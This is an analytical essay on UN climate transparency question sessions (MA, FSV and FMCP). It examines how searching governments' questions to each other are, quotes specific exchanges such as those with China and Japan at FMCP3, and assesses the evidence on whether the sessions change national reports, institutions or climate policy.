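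Part of the answer may lie in who wanted the sessions. *Performing accountability* finds that developed countries, which had pushed for this scrutiny, used the early FSV workshops partly to show that the process was legitimate and worth continuing. They did this by asking questions and often praising those who took part. Several developing countries were more wary of this scrutiny. India, for example, argued during the negotiations on the Paris rules that the transparency system should not limit countries' freedom to decide their own pledges. A government that takes this view has some reason not to question others too closely, since it will have to answer questions itself later.

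This would help explain why China and India have asked questions orally but never in writing. In the FSV, China typically asked other developing countries friendly questions, such as asking Brazil to share its experience of combining climate and development goals, and such questions don't need a written record. The explanation works less well for small island states, many of which want more scrutiny of large emitters but still rarely ask questions. A shortage of people seems a more likely reason in their case.

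C2ES suggested in 2025 that ministers should present their countries' reports, to raise the sessions' profile. At FMCP3, Australia sent its climate minister, Chris Bowen, who was about to lead the negotiations in Antalya, and Brazil sent André Corrêa do Lago, the president of the previous year's climate conference. Both had an unusual stake in the UN process. Most of the other countries appear to have sent officials.

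## How searching are the questions, and what answers do they get?

Most questions are about how a country collects its data, how it does its calculations or what it has learned. A few are about why its emissions or energy use seem inconsistent with its target, and hardly any suggest that it should do more. The answers are often long and sometimes frank, but the government that asked almost never gets to respond.

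### The early FSV workshops

*Performing accountability* is the most detailed study of what governments say to each other in these sessions. The researchers transcribed the questions and answers, but not the opening presentations, from the first four FSV workshops, held in May and November of 2016 and 2017. Thirty-five developing countries appeared at these workshops, and at least one researcher attended each.

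They sorted the transcripts with ATLAS.ti, a program for coding text by theme. For every question, they noted who asked it, which country it was for and what it was about. They chose three broad topics in advance: the systems a country uses to measure and report its emissions, its actions to cut them, and the support it needs or receives from abroad. They drew the narrower topics from the transcripts. They judged the answers by reading them through, without coding them, so their findings about questions are firmer than those about answers.

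Governments asked the most questions about measuring and reporting, followed by cutting emissions. Only a handful of questions across the four workshops concerned support. The proportions were similar each time, except that support hardly came up at the first workshop.

Delegates' questions on measuring and reporting were mostly about emissions inventories and how ministries and agencies share the work of gathering data. They often asked whether a country still used the 1996 inventory guidelines of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change or had moved to the fuller 2006 version. Turkey asked Serbia what was hardest about setting up a complete system. Serbia replied that its ministries did not understand that they needed to monitor and report on their own actions. That was a fairly candid answer for a government to give on a webcast, and many other countries described similar trouble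 getting data.

Questions about cutting emissions usually concerned policies already in place. Japan, for instance, often asked countries to name their most important measures. Delegates seldom asked how a government had decided what to do. New Zealand did ask Israel how it had divided its planned cuts between sectors, and Israel described a consultation with domestic interest groups.

The lack of questions about support surprised the researchers, because money matters a great deal to developing countries and donors could have used the answers to set priorities. One reason they give is that developing countries could choose whether to report on support but had to report an inventory.

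Governments also may not know the answers. Argentina said it was hard to separate climate finance from other flows of money. South Korea and India asked Thailand about support for its energy plans. Thailand said it aimed to cut energy emissions by 7 percent on its own and by up to 20 percent with support, but that it was difficult to estimate how much support its energy-efficiency measures would need.

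Delegates often began with praise. Austria said it was "particularly impressed" by Tunisia's climate strategy up to 2050, and China called India's solar programme a good example to the world. Some of this is ordinary diplomatic manners, but it was common enough that the researchers coined the phrase "naming and praising". Delegates also praised countries for admitting difficulties. The United States commended Bosnia and Herzegovina for identifying what it lacked the capacity to do, and Singapore thanked Vietnam for being so open about its problems. This may have made it easier for the next country to be open too, though the researchers did not test that.

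Delegates avoided asking whether a country was doing enough, and they seem to have been more cautious than the FSV's ban on judging domestic policies required. The researchers found no sign that countries considered any questions inappropriate, even those asking for more detail on plans to cut emissions.

The study quotes one objection about scope, which Brazil made when China asked it a friendly question about combining climate and development goals. Brazil called this "beyond the scope of this exercise", but said it welcomed the question and had always regarded climate change as a development issue. The rule against judging domestic policy can't have blocked many questions if this was the kind that prompted an objection.

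### The mix of questions in other sessions

Later FSV workshops look similar. The UNFCCC record of one of Indonesia's appearances lists eight topics that other governments raised, and only one was how the country planned to meet its 2030 target. Most of the others concerned inventories, data and registries. Before the fourteenth workshop, six delegations sent Indonesia 17 written questions. Its presentation, which is on the UNFCCC website, covers topics including emission factors for livestock and the separation of international aviation from shipping.

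Questions in the MA were more often about cutting emissions than those in the FSV. According to the UNFCCC, most questions at the June 2015 session for 24 developed countries concerned policies in different sectors, estimates of their effects and the use of carbon markets to meet 2020 targets. Delegates also asked how countries would avoid counting the same carbon credit twice. The difference makes sense because developed countries had long experience with inventories, and other governments therefore had less reason to ask how they compiled them.

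Some of the MA questions were also pointed. In UNFCCC's *Multilateral assessment Questions and answers France* (2017), Brazil asked whether France had its own target for 2020. France had reported a goal of cutting emissions by 40 percent by 2030, but the 20 percent cut for 2020 applied to the EU as a whole. France took the full two months allowed to reply.

Nobody seems to have coded MA transcripts the way *Performing accountability* coded the FSV. *Disclosure or obfuscation in climate finance*, by Bergsvik, Gupta and Möller, comes closest. It covers eighteen countries, including China, India, Germany and the United States, that went through reporting and review between 2014 and 2020, and compares what each disclosed about climate finance in its reports, in the expert reviews and in video recordings of the question sessions. The conference abstract describes this method but gives no results,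 so it doesn't show whether donors faced harder questions about money than recipients did.

The secretariat itself sorted the questions from the first FMCP round into technical and policy questions. UNFCCC's *Reflection session on FMCP* (2025) counts 39 of the 47 written questions as technical and eight as policy questions. Of the 21 questions asked aloud, 13 were technical and eight were about policy. Policy questions made up 17 percent of the written questions and 38 percent of those asked in the meeting. Only three small countries answered, so these percentages could easily have been different, but one would expect a higher policy share in the meeting because questions about inventory methods are hard to answer on the spot.

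A technical question can be difficult, since a government may have good reasons to dislike being asked about missing data or doubtful assumptions.

### Nineteen questions to China

All seven delegations that wrote questions for FMCP3 sent at least one to China. The China volume of the UNFCCC's *Facilitative, Multilateral Consideration of Progress* (2026) contains 19 questions, six of them from Canada, and China answered all 19.

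| What the question asks for | Number | Example | China's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification of data, methods or plans | 12 | Canada: what is the new method for calculating carbon intensity? | A list of the industrial sources it now includes |
| Experience or needs | 5 | South Korea: what was difficult about moving to the new type of report? | Coordinating the agencies involved, plus a long list of technical problems |
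| Explanation of a gap between target and trend | 1 | South Korea: how will China get from 17.9 percent non-fossil energy in 2023 to about 25 percent in 2030? | The share had reached 21.7 percent by 2025 |
| Challenge to a target or policy | 1 | Japan: will China raise a 2030 target that it has already met? | It has no current plans to |

Some questions could be classed as either clarification or experience. Either way, 15 of the 19 are about how China counts or reports things. Only four are about what it is doing to cut emissions: the two in the table about targets, one about methane and one about its carbon market.

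South Korea's question about non-fossil energy was good because it drew on China's own figures to suggest that "further efforts will be needed". China's reply was also useful. It gave a figure for 2025, two years newer than the one in its report, which largely resolves the concern. The non-fossil share had been rising by almost two percentage points a year, and China now needs only about 3.3 more points in five years to meet its target.

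South Korea pointed out that fossil fuels still supplied 81.8 percent of China's energy, and asked for China's main strategies to speed up the shift away from them. China's reply gives many figures on wind and solar power and a plan to double non-fossil energy in ten years, but it does not mention coal.

Japan's question came closest to a challenge. China had promised 1,200 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity by 2030 and passed that level in 2024. Japan asked whether China would raise the target. China answered clearly, and on the public record, that it did not currently plan to. It said that it had 1,840 gigawatts by the end of 2025 and would aim for 3,600 gigawatts by 2035. It could have replied instead that the level of its targets was outside the FMCP's scope.

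Several of the clarification questions drew out useful information. China's report gave emissions for only three years (2005, 2020 and 2021) and included no projections. New Zealand asked whether the next report would include them. China said it had not made enough progress to do so and was seeking financial and technical support. Other governments therefore know in advance that China's second report will also lack an official forecast to compare with its targets.

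Canada asked China about its carbon intensity, the amount of carbon dioxide emitted per unit of economic output, which China has a target for reducing. China explained that the measure now also includes some emissions from industrial processes, such as making ammonia, ethylene and ferroalloys. This answered Canada's question precisely, but China gave no figure for how much the wider coverage changes its reported progress, which someone checking the target would want to know next.

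Other answers were weaker. Japan asked which sectors or statistics were the main obstacle to producing more recent emissions data. China replied that it was a vast country with many industries and that data took time to check, but did not name a sector. The EU asked a similar question and got an identical answer. When Canada asked how China had estimated its need for climate finance, China listed the think tanks and universities whose publications it had used but did not explain the method.

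The delegations were partly responsible for the repetition. Japan, South Korea and the EU all asked about missing years in the inventory, and New Zealand and the EU both asked about projections. Officials can see each other's questions on the portal, but that doesn't help much when they all submit them at the last minute. Two of the 19 questions arrived on 7 April and the other 17 on 8 April, the final day.

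South Korea looked for gaps between targets and results elsewhere too. In the Japan volume of the UNFCCC's *Facilitative, Multilateral Consideration of Progress* (2026), South Korea pointed out a "notable gap" between the emission cuts Japan's power sector had achieved by 2022 and those expected by 2030.

### The questions that ran out of time

At FMCP3, 42 oral questions, or 28 percent of those the UNFCCC counted, went unanswered for lack of time. Almost all the countries concerned have since replied in writing.

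Some sets of countries ran shorter of time than others, so whether a delegate heard a spoken answer depended partly on which set the country being questioned was in. The nine countries that appeared on the first morning have posted no written follow-up answers, and neither have the four in the last set. All 21 written answers on the UNFCCC page for the session come from the five sets in between, where only Argentina, Costa Rica and Thailand have posted none.

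Eight of the replies, from Canada, China, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, New Zealand, Norway and Singapore, deal with 22 questions. Only four of these are mainly about data or reporting, compared with 15 of the 19 that China received in writing. The 22 are the questions that delegates did not get through in the meeting, so they are not a random sample. But they fit the secretariat's count for FMCP1, in which policy questions made up a larger share of those asked aloud than of those asked in writing.

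Three of the 22 questions are about a gap or a worrying trend in relation to a target. In one, Saudi Arabia, a major oil exporter, asked Indonesia how its growing reliance on coal fitted with Indonesia's 2030 pledge. Indonesia had reported that coal's share of its final energy consumption grew from 5 percent in 2000 to 25 percent in 2022.

The answer in UNFCCC's *Written responses by Indonesia* (2026) is unusually direct, and a critic of Indonesia's policy could use most of it as evidence. Indonesia acknowledged that its energy system remained heavily dependent on fossil fuels and said that its strategy was not based on eliminating coal immediately. Its target for energy emissions in 2030 is about 21 percent below what it would expect without new policies, which still leaves room for emissions to grow. It was also counting on large emissions savings from forests and land to make up for slower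 change in energy.

Poland asked Canada whether a rise in emissions between 2021 and 2022, which Canada's report had attributed to a drought that reduced crops on the prairies, would affect the 2030 target. Canada's answer in UNFCCC's *Written responses by Canada* (2026) is short and specific. Canada did not expect the problem to continue, and its latest projections included a credit of about 25 million tonnes from land and forests in 2030.

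Japan has a target of cutting emissions by 46 percent by 2030 and says it will also try for 50 percent. Poland noticed that Japan's report contained no extra policies for the higher figure and that its projections stopped at 46 percent, so it asked what Japan was doing to reach 50. Japan had a month to respond. Its full reply, in UNFCCC's *Written responses by Japan* (2026), is one sentence that promises to "continue to challenge ourselves to reach the higher goal of 50%" and names no measures.

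Japan was far more forthcoming when Ireland asked what it was doing about the experts' recommendations on its land-use inventory. Japan went through five recommendations by number. It had dealt with three in its April 2026 inventory, would resolve a fourth by changing its source of forest data, and could only partly address the fifth for now. The designers probably hoped the stages would connect this way, with one government using the expert review to check on another. But Ireland's question was about the quality of Japan's inventory, not the level of its emissions.

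The difference between Japan's two replies is fairly typical. Countries answer most fully when an official can look up the facts, and least fully when asked what the government will do next. In reply to a question from the Cook Islands about quality control, UNFCCC's *Written responses by Singapore* (2026) describes four stages of checking, ending with approval by the Cabinet. In reply to a question from Canada, UNFCCC's *Written responses by China* (2026) gives coal's share of China's energy as 53.2 percent in 2024, down from 72.4 percent two decades earlier. It doesn't give the amount of coal China burns or when China expects that amount to fall.

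One likely reason is that most of the people answering are officials, who can explain a policy but cannot announce a new one. They can give a substantive answer about future plans only if ministers have already made a decision.

Even a mild question can sometimes bring out important information. New Zealand's statement mentioned phasing out coal for industrial heat, and the Netherlands asked which policies would ensure this. According to UNFCCC's *Written responses by New Zealand* (2026), a regulation currently requires the phase-out by 2037 for low and medium temperatures, but the government is replacing its planning system and does not expect to carry the regulation forward. It intends to rely instead on its emissions trading scheme, which puts a price on emissions but, as New Zealand describes it, sets no end date for coal. The final decision was still to come, but the answer showed that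 the main policy behind New Zealand's statement would probably disappear.

UNFCCC's *Written responses by Malaysia* (2026) also contains frank answers about unfinished work. When the Philippines asked what had been difficult about setting up a carbon market, Malaysia replied that banks, regulators and developers were not all ready for it and that the law needed to enforce its plans was still a draft. When Malaysia asked why Japan's emissions had fallen, Japan attributed part of the decline to lower steel and factory output rather than crediting its climate policies with all of it.

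### Asking several countries the same thing

In the same set, Malawi asked several donors how they would make sure that the new international commitment on climate finance delivered predictable and accessible money. The question has identical wording in the replies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand and Norway, including the transcription error "grub stock take" (for "global stocktake").

This makes the answers easy to compare. Canada gave a goal of more than C$13 billion over five years, which it said would include some development-bank money and private investment as well as its core public finance. New Zealand said it had met its target of NZ$1.3 billion for 2022–2025, provided all the money as grants, and spent over 60 percent of it on helping countries adapt to climate change. UNFCCC's *Written responses by Norway* (2026) says a target for after 2026 was still under consideration. Japan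 promised to continue its support but gave no amounts.

At the early FSV workshops, the few questions about support mostly concerned what developing countries needed or received. Here a least developed country asked rich countries what they would provide, which the merged session allows. This is only one question, but a small delegation can get comparable information with little effort by asking every donor in a set the same thing.

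### No second question

At the early FSV workshops, the chair usually collected questions from several governments before the country answered them all together. *Performing accountability* reports that in a few cases the country then asked whether its answer had been satisfactory, but the chair cited the lack of time and moved on. The paper concludes that there was almost no room for dialogue, though it found the answers comprehensive, full of technical detail and apparently given in good faith.

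The FMCP also pools questions and has the same problem. Follow-up replies arrive after the delegates have left, and the rules give the government that asked no further chance to say that a reply did not address its question.

Delegates could use the meeting to follow up on a country's written answers, but none of the 22 questions that went unanswered at FMCP3 refers to one. Four respond to something in the country's presentation or statement, and most of the others are based on its report or are about a general topic.

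Czechia's question about Canada's rules on methane from oil and gas repeated one the EU had asked in the written phase. Canada noted this and gave the same answer again. Czechia is an EU member, so its own side already had the reply. It could have asked about something in that reply instead, such as why the new rules would not start to apply until 2028.

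## Do the sessions change national policy?

There seems to be no documented case of a government changing a climate policy or target because of a question in the MA, the FSV or the FMCP. There is some evidence, mostly from officials' own accounts, that reporting, expert review and questioning together have helped developing countries collect better data on their emissions.

Few researchers have looked for either effect. *Climate transparency's unmet promises* (Gupta, van Asselt and colleagues, 2025) points out that transparency has been the most prominent item on the agenda of the UN climate talks for three decades, and that the largest share of the secretariat's core budget in 2024 went to its transparency division. Yet the paper finds very little empirical research on what the reporting and reviewing have achieved. There may therefore be no documented case partly because so few people have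 looked for one. Still, the sessions have been running since 2014, and the governments and organisations that promote them would have had good reason to publicise a success.

A session could improve a country's next report, strengthen the ministries and agencies that collect data and make plans, or lead the government to change a policy or target. Evidence for one of these effects is only weak evidence for the others. As Weikmans and colleagues point out, a country can file a complete report on time and still do very little about its emissions.

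### Six routes from transparency to action

Weikmans and colleagues describe six ways reporting and review could lead governments to make stronger pledges. Their paper is about the transparency system as a whole. The second and third columns of this table go beyond the paper by applying each of the six ways to the question sessions.

| Route | What a question session could add | What one would have to observe |
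|---|---|---|
| Officials notice a gap between promises and policies while preparing a report | A reason to look at the gap before foreign delegates ask about it | Officials who trace a new policy to their preparation for a session |
| International campaigners shame laggards or praise leaders | Public answers that campaigners can quote | A campaign that uses an answer, then a response from the government |
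| Critics at home, such as opposition politicians, auditors and litigants, put pressure on their government | Official statements to use in parliament or court | A debate, audit or lawsuit that cites an answer, then a change in policy |
| Other governments put pressure on a country | The questioning itself | Critical questions about a policy, then a change that officials attribute to them |
| Clear information on climate finance gives developing countries the confidence to promise more | Questions to donors, which the FMCP allows | A developing country that strengthens its NDC after a donor's answer |
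| The global stocktake, a five-yearly review of collective progress, shows that the world is off track | A small addition to the evidence | A stocktake that draws on session records, then NDCs that respond to it |

The sessions could influence national policy most directly through pressure from other governments. In theory, governments care what others think of them because they will need each other's cooperation later. But this pressure only works if delegates express disapproval, or at least doubt, and they rarely do so in these sessions. Gupta and colleagues argue that accountability requires a standard of performance and a judgment about whether a country has met it. The UNFCCC process has neither for judging how ambitious or fair a country's efforts are.

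*Entry into force and then?* (2017), an article on how states could answer for their Paris pledges, argues that a government's reputation is more at risk when its commitment is precise, but the Paris Agreement does not divide its global goal into national shares. The article does give one likely example of peer pressure from before the Paris conference, when 188 of 196 Parties submitted preliminary pledges, far more than expected. But this was pressure to submit a pledge, and it grew as more governments announced theirs. It did not come from questioning in MA sessions, which covered only targets for 2020.

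Peer pressure may also work better on some countries than on others. Weikmans and colleagues expect a government that is clearly off track to concentrate on meeting its current NDC rather than on writing a stronger one. They think it could be easier to push a country that is about to beat its target. Japan tried something like this at FMCP3 when it asked about China's wind and solar target, which China had already met, but China did not promise a higher one. This is only one exchange, but the conditions were about as favourable as they get, because the target was precise, nobody disputed that China had met it, and Japan asked directly.

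Critics at home can do more than foreign delegates, because they can vote against a government, audit it or take it to court. *Entry into force and then?* describes how the Hague District Court ruled in 2015 that the Dutch state had to cut emissions to at least 25 percent below their 1990 level by 2020. The judges relied partly on international norms, scientific analysis and the government's own statements about climate policy. An answer in a question session is also a government statement, so a litigant could use one in the same way. But the article does not connect the Dutch case, or its other examples of domestic pressure, with the MA. In one of those examples, the Swedish parliament repeatedly urged the government to evaluate its climate policies better, and the government responded with plans for an independent council to do so.

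For an answer to matter at home, voters or politicians have to care what foreigners think. Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz tested this in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance with International Agreements* (2022), using survey experiments with national samples in the United States. Criticism from foreign countries made people more supportive of complying with the Paris Agreement. The effect was largest for a country that had partly kept its commitments, but a government could weaken it by defending itself. Democrats were more receptive to the criticism than Republicans.

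The finding about self-defence matters here because the government answering questions gets the last word in the sessions. The experiments also left out most of the steps by which a session could change policy. Respondents read about the criticism in the survey, but few voters are likely to come across an FMCP webcast. The experiments did not test whether polite questions have the same effect as open criticism, or whether governments change their policies when opinion shifts.

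International campaigners can assess national pledges without the sessions. Before the Paris conference, groups such as Climate Action Tracker published their own assessments, based on the written pledges. According to Weikmans and colleagues, the media discussed these assessments, negotiators debated them in the corridors, and they strengthened the argument that the pledges fell short. Differences in how countries define their targets now limit this work, and a session could help if delegates asked for the missing definitions. Some of the clarification questions to China at FMCP3 were of this kind. Nobody seems to have checked whether campaigners used the answers.

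Governments have no common definition of climate finance, and the rules let donors report loans at face value, so a $50 million loan can look the same in a report as a $50 million grant. Gupta and colleagues conclude that donors' reports have largely failed to build trust. Questions could clear up some of this, but they can't produce commitments that a donor has not made. When Malawi questioned donors at FMCP3, Norway and Japan gave no amounts for the coming years. Canada did give a figure, but there is no sign so far that an answer like this has led a developing country to strengthen its NDC.

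The sessions probably contribute least to the global stocktake. Weikmans and colleagues found it unclear whether FMCP summaries would count as a formal input, and the summaries published since then contain no findings that a stocktake could use. *Lessons from GST1 and latest NDCs*, from the French policy institute IDDRI, examines how seven large developing countries took the first stocktake into account in their new NDCs. That stocktake ended in 2023, two years before the first FMCP session, so the FMCP cannot have contributed to any influence it had.

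Harrould-Kolieb, Van Asselt and Weikmans describe seven pathways through which reporting and review could change what states do. They derive these from theories of why states comply with treaties and illustrate them with examples from several agreements. They call the pathways "idealized" and say that little is known about how such changes actually happen.

### Better reports

If the sessions have any effect, it should show up first in the reports. Governments control what goes into the reports, most of the questions are about them, and each country has to write a new one every two years.

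In *Transparency Adherence Indices*, published in Climate Policy, Romain Weikmans and Aarti Gupta measured how closely countries followed the reporting rules in the early years of the MA and the FSV. They used the findings of the expert teams that check each report to score countries on how fully they took part and how well they met the mandatory requirements. They did not count optional topics, such as adaptation to climate change.

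The scores varied widely and did not clearly improve overall after 2014. Among the developed countries in the main group, Finland scored highest. The United States scored lowest, mainly because it did not submit its third biennial report, due during the first Trump administration.

This is weak evidence against the idea that questioning improves reports. Almost all developed countries went through the MA in 2014 and 2015. If the experience had made governments more careful, their later reports would probably have scored better. But the indices can't show how countries would have scored without the MA, and some might have done worse. The scores also reflect whether a report contains what the rules require, not whether its numbers are right. A government could respond to questions with better data and get the same score as before.

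Developed countries followed the reporting rules most closely on emissions data, less closely on progress towards their targets, and least closely on the support they gave to developing countries. The MA did not cover support, which could explain why reporting on it was weakest, but reporting on progress towards targets was also weak even though that was a main subject of the MA. Politics may explain more of the pattern. Weikmans and colleagues doubt that a lack of capacity alone explains the gaps in rich countries' reports on support.

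The developing countries with the worst reporting records never reached a session, because a country had to file a biennial update report before it could have an FSV workshop and be questioned. Seven of the 20 developing countries with the largest emissions had not filed one by February 2020, more than five years after the first were due. Even countries that favour the system don't always report well. South Africa has consistently supported the UNFCCC's transparency rules in the negotiations, but Weikmans and Gupta found its adherence to them relatively low.

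In some cases, a country fixed a problem before another government raised it. Japan, for instance, corrected some of the problems in its land-use inventory two months before Ireland asked about them at FMCP3. The prospect of questions may have encouraged Japan's officials to make the corrections, but the expert review is the simpler explanation.

### Stronger institutions

The evidence is better for effects on institutions, meaning the offices, routines and legal powers a government uses to gather data and plan. Most of it comes from developing countries, many of which had to build these institutions from scratch.

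Thirteen countries took part in the first FSV workshop. *Entry into force and then?* reports that several of them said the process had influenced their domestic systems for measuring and reporting emissions, prepared them for the Paris rules, or both. This is the most direct evidence available about an actual question session. But officials could be expected to say such things out of politeness after a new UN process, and being better prepared for future reporting is a fairly modest benefit.

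*Exploring the links between climate transparency and mitigation policy* (2023) examines whether international consultation and analysis, which consists of the expert analysis and the FSV, had increased the "reflexive capacity" of governments in Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and Mexico. This term means the ability to recognise demands for information about emission cuts, think about them and respond. The study draws on interviews with government officials, UNFCCC staff and experts, observation of the process, and a large number of documents.

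The study found that the process helped officials understand why transparency mattered and become more skilled at technical reporting, and that the five countries improved how they produced and published information. But it treats the expert analysis and the facilitative sharing of views (FSV) as one process, so it can't show how much the questions contributed. The experts work with a government for months, while the FSV gives it about half an hour of public attention, so any skill officials gained in compiling inventories probably came from the experts.

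The study also found that the same skills helped the five governments defend their claim to lighter responsibilities than developed countries, at a time when others were asking more of them. The process's supporters may not have wanted this effect. A ministry that knows its own data well can use it to plan deeper cuts or to argue that the country has done enough. The researchers expect better capacity and closer scrutiny to lead to more ambitious policies eventually, but their evidence of actual change concerns information, not policy.

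Kamil, Bush and Gupta (2021), in *Does climate transparency enhance the reflexive capacity of state actors*, found something similar in Indonesia's energy sector. Working with the country's system for measuring and reporting emissions helped officials adjust their data and reorganise institutions that had competing rules and practices. Indonesia built this system partly in response to international demands, but it operates domestically all year and does not depend on foreign delegates' questions. Despite the better data, Indonesia has burned more coal, an increase that Saudi Arabia asked about at FMCP3.

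#### The case of Serbia

Serbia's case shows how easy it would be to give a session too much credit. *Facilitative Sharing of Views* (Republic of Serbia, 2017), the government's presentation at the FSV workshop on 10 November 2017, described who was responsible for what. The environment ministry handled climate policy and reporting, and the environmental protection agency compiled the inventory. Their data came from sources including the statistical office, several other ministries, the traffic police and individual factories. At the same workshop, Serbia admitted in reply to Turkey that its ministries had not understood the need to monitor and report.

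In March 2021, Serbia adopted its first climate law, which set up a legal framework for monitoring and reporting emissions. Less than four years earlier, its government had admitted to a problem in this area in answer to a question. The timing fits quite well with the idea that the session influenced the law. According to ICAP (2021), an international forum of governments interested in carbon markets, the bill was first proposed more than two and a half years before it was adopted, which means 2018 at the latest, within a year of the workshop.

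But Serbia's wish to join the EU explains the law much better than Turkey's question does. ICAP notes that the new monitoring system mirrors the one the EU uses for its carbon market, and Balkan Green Energy News reported that the draft law came out of a project to help Serbia adopt EU climate legislation and meet its reporting duties to the UNFCCC. The UN process therefore deserves some of the credit, because it requires Serbia to report. Turkey's question may have added a little embarrassment, but nothing suggests that the law depended on it.

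#### Institutions for whose priorities?

Stronger reporting institutions also require money and staff, and their purpose matters. In *Transparency is what states make of it*, van Deursen and Gupta (2024) studied how governments negotiated the parts of the Paris rules that don't concern emission cuts. They read 72 written submissions from 2015 to 2021 and reports on 36 negotiating sessions. They also observed four recent rounds of talks and interviewed twelve negotiators and experts, three of them from developing countries.

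Many developing countries wanted to report what they needed to adapt to climate change, hoping this would bring in money. Developed countries resisted because they feared standardised figures on needs would constrain them in the negotiations on a new finance goal. The final rules cover adaptation needs only superficially and make reporting on adaptation voluntary, while reporting on emissions is mandatory. Van Deursen and Gupta conclude that it remains unclear whether taking part will help developing countries produce information relevant to their own priorities.

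Gupta and colleagues study the politics behind the rules and do not measure what reporting does inside a country. But their study gives a reason to be careful with the word "stronger". They worry that a very poor country with tiny emissions might assign its few climate specialists to an emissions inventory when it has more use for data on floods or harvests. The promised reward for reporting is also uncertain, since Kenya and the Philippines are among the largest recipients of climate finance and have submitted very few reports.

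People who work on reporting tend to be more positive. The Partnership on Transparency in the Paris Agreement's *Benefits of Climate Transparency* uses examples from developed and developing countries to argue that good reporting systems improve policymaking and raise ambition. UNEP-CCC's *Global Transparency Community Meetings Advance Data-Driven Climate Action* quotes Thuso Tserane, who coordinates South Africa's BTR, as saying that transparency "helps improve decision-making" and supports more effective climate action. He was talking about a meeting in Naivasha, Kenya, where reporting officials shared their experiences, not about an FMCP session. People who work on reporting know it best and may well be right about their own ministries, but their jobs and budgets also depend on it.

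### Changed policies and targets

Gupta and colleagues reason that if better reporting led to more action, the countries that report most extensively should also be among the most ambitious. They find no such pattern, but they don't take this as proof that reporting is useless, since many other things affect a country's ambition.

India made the same argument more bluntly in a 2021 report to the UNFCCC. It wrote that developed countries had been promoting and practising transparency for decades, and that by now this "must be deemed to have produced scant results by their own standards". India is hardly neutral, since it has long resisted outside scrutiny of its climate policy. But its point is difficult to dismiss, because developed countries had justified the system partly as a way to raise ambition.

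Even if ambitious countries turned out to be the best reporters, it would not be clear which came first. Weikmans and Gupta raise the possibility that ambition produces transparency, since a government proud of its climate policy has good reason to report fully and welcome questions, while a failing one has reason to be late or vague. This is only a hypothesis for now. If it is right, the early FMCP rounds, which consisted largely of governments that had reported promptly, were full of the countries that needed pressure least. But good reporting and high ambition should go together whichever one produces the other, so the absence of that pattern counts somewhat against both explanations.

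Max van Deursen's doctoral research, which included case studies of India and South Africa, reached a similar conclusion about the system as a whole. *Multilateralism for Whom?* (2026), Wageningen University & Research's summary of the thesis, reports "limited evidence" that transparency holds less ambitious countries to account or leads to more climate action. *Transparency in multilateral climate politics* (Gupta and van Asselt, 2019) found that reporting and review reflect governments' disputes over who should answer to whom, and do not necessarily reduce them.

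None of this work gives an example of a government changing a policy or target because of another government's question. The answers from FMCP3 don't either. Where they mention policy changes, such as New Zealand's plan to drop its rule on coal for industrial heat, the government had started on the change before anyone asked. New Zealand's change also weakened its policy.

The sessions may still have changed policy in ways that nobody has recorded. An official might return from Bonn and use an awkward question from another country to win an argument with the finance ministry. That would leave no public trace, and the government would have little reason to disclose that the question had changed its policy.

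The sessions might also change the policies of the governments that ask the questions. Many questions are requests for advice. The Philippines, for example, asked Malaysia what had been difficult about setting up a carbon market. If the answer helps the Philippines design a better one, the session will have changed policy in the Philippines rather than in Malaysia. Earlier analysts credited the MA and the FSV with helping governments learn from each other, but Weikmans and colleagues found that the evidence was mostly anecdotal.

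It is too early to expect the FMCP to have changed targets. Governments were due to submit their latest round of NDCs in 2025, and only twelve countries had answered questions by the end of that year. The next round is not due until 2030. The older sessions have had enough time, since the MA ran for ten years and the FSV has run for just as long, but there is no documented case of either changing national policy.

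### Why the effect is hard to isolate

A country that answers questions has usually just written a report and gone through an expert review, and the same few officials tend to work on all three. If the country later sets up a new data office, the reason could be the report, the review or the session. It could also be a new minister, a foreign grant or, as in Serbia, the wish to join the EU, and the officials may not know which it was.

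There is also no good comparison group. Countries that have not faced questions are mostly those that have not reported, and they differ from countries that have in capacity and often in political will. Comparing the two groups would mix the effect of the session with the effect of whatever led a country to take part.

The second BTRs will allow a better test, at least of the sessions' effect on reports. Experts raise many points about each report, and other governments ask about only some of them. If countries are more likely to fix the points that governments asked about than similar points that they didn't, the questions probably made a difference. Delegates may pick the points that are easiest to fix, or ones a country has already promised to address, so a researcher would have to choose the comparisons carefully.

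Such a test would not work for policies, because the expert reviewers are not allowed to judge them and there is no list of points to compare. A researcher would have to interview the officials who drafted the answers to find out whether the question reached anyone who could change the policy.

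## Should the sessions be made tougher?

The FMCP's rules already allow many harder questions. Delegates may ask whether a country will meet its target, for example, but few do. According to C2ES, some of the countries that answered questions in Belém in November 2025 had invited difficult ones and felt that nobody asked any. The questioning is therefore gentle partly out of habit, which delegates could change at the next session, and partly because of rules that the Parties would have to renegotiate by consensus.

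### The risk of ritual

Critics worry that governments will treat the sessions as a formality. Some scholars of the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN member states question each other about human rights, use the term "ritualism" for states that take part to little effect. *Performing accountability* borrows the term to describe a similar risk in the FSV, where governments asked one-off questions, had little time or capacity for more, and recommended no follow-up.

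South Africa made much the same complaint to the UNFCCC in 2017. It criticised the lack of dialogue and of recommendations on what a country could do after its workshop, and it also objected to the timetable. So rich countries aren't the only ones calling for more demanding sessions.

Campbell-Durufle (2020), writing on the Cambridge International Law Journal's blog, objects to the limits on subject matter. He finds that the FMCP makes governments answer for how they pursue their goals, but not for the goals themselves. A country could set itself an easy target, meet it and answer every question truthfully. The limit is a little less strict than he suggests, since China answered when Japan asked whether it would raise a target, although China was free to decline.

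Better information may not be enough either. Gupta and van Deursen (2025), in *Making transparent the accountability deficit in the global climate regime*, warn that reports can reveal politically awkward facts without anyone using them to hold a government to account.

### Why governments wanted restraint

Simon Stiell, the head of the UN climate secretariat, called the FMCP "a dialogue, not a review" after its first session. He described it as a constructive conversation aimed at collective progress, UNFCCC reported. The transparency framework under Article 13 of the Paris Agreement also aims to build "mutual trust and confidence", alongside promoting effective implementation. By that standard, a session succeeds if Guyana explains how its ministries share data and other countries pick up ideas, even if nobody feels any pressure.

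Defenders also argue that restraint keeps developing countries in the process, and the history gives them some support. *Is Enhanced Transparency the “Backbone” of the Paris Agreement?* (van Deursen and Gupta, 2024) uses reports on 25 rounds of climate talks between 2009 and 2015 to trace what each group wanted. Most developing countries wanted to keep separate rules for rich and poor. New Zealand brokered the compromise, in which every country would write its own pledge but all would accept a common transparency system. Most governments carefully avoided "the 'a-word'", accountability, in the Paris talks, according to *Entry into force and then?* (Karlsson-Vinkhuyzen and colleagues, 2018).

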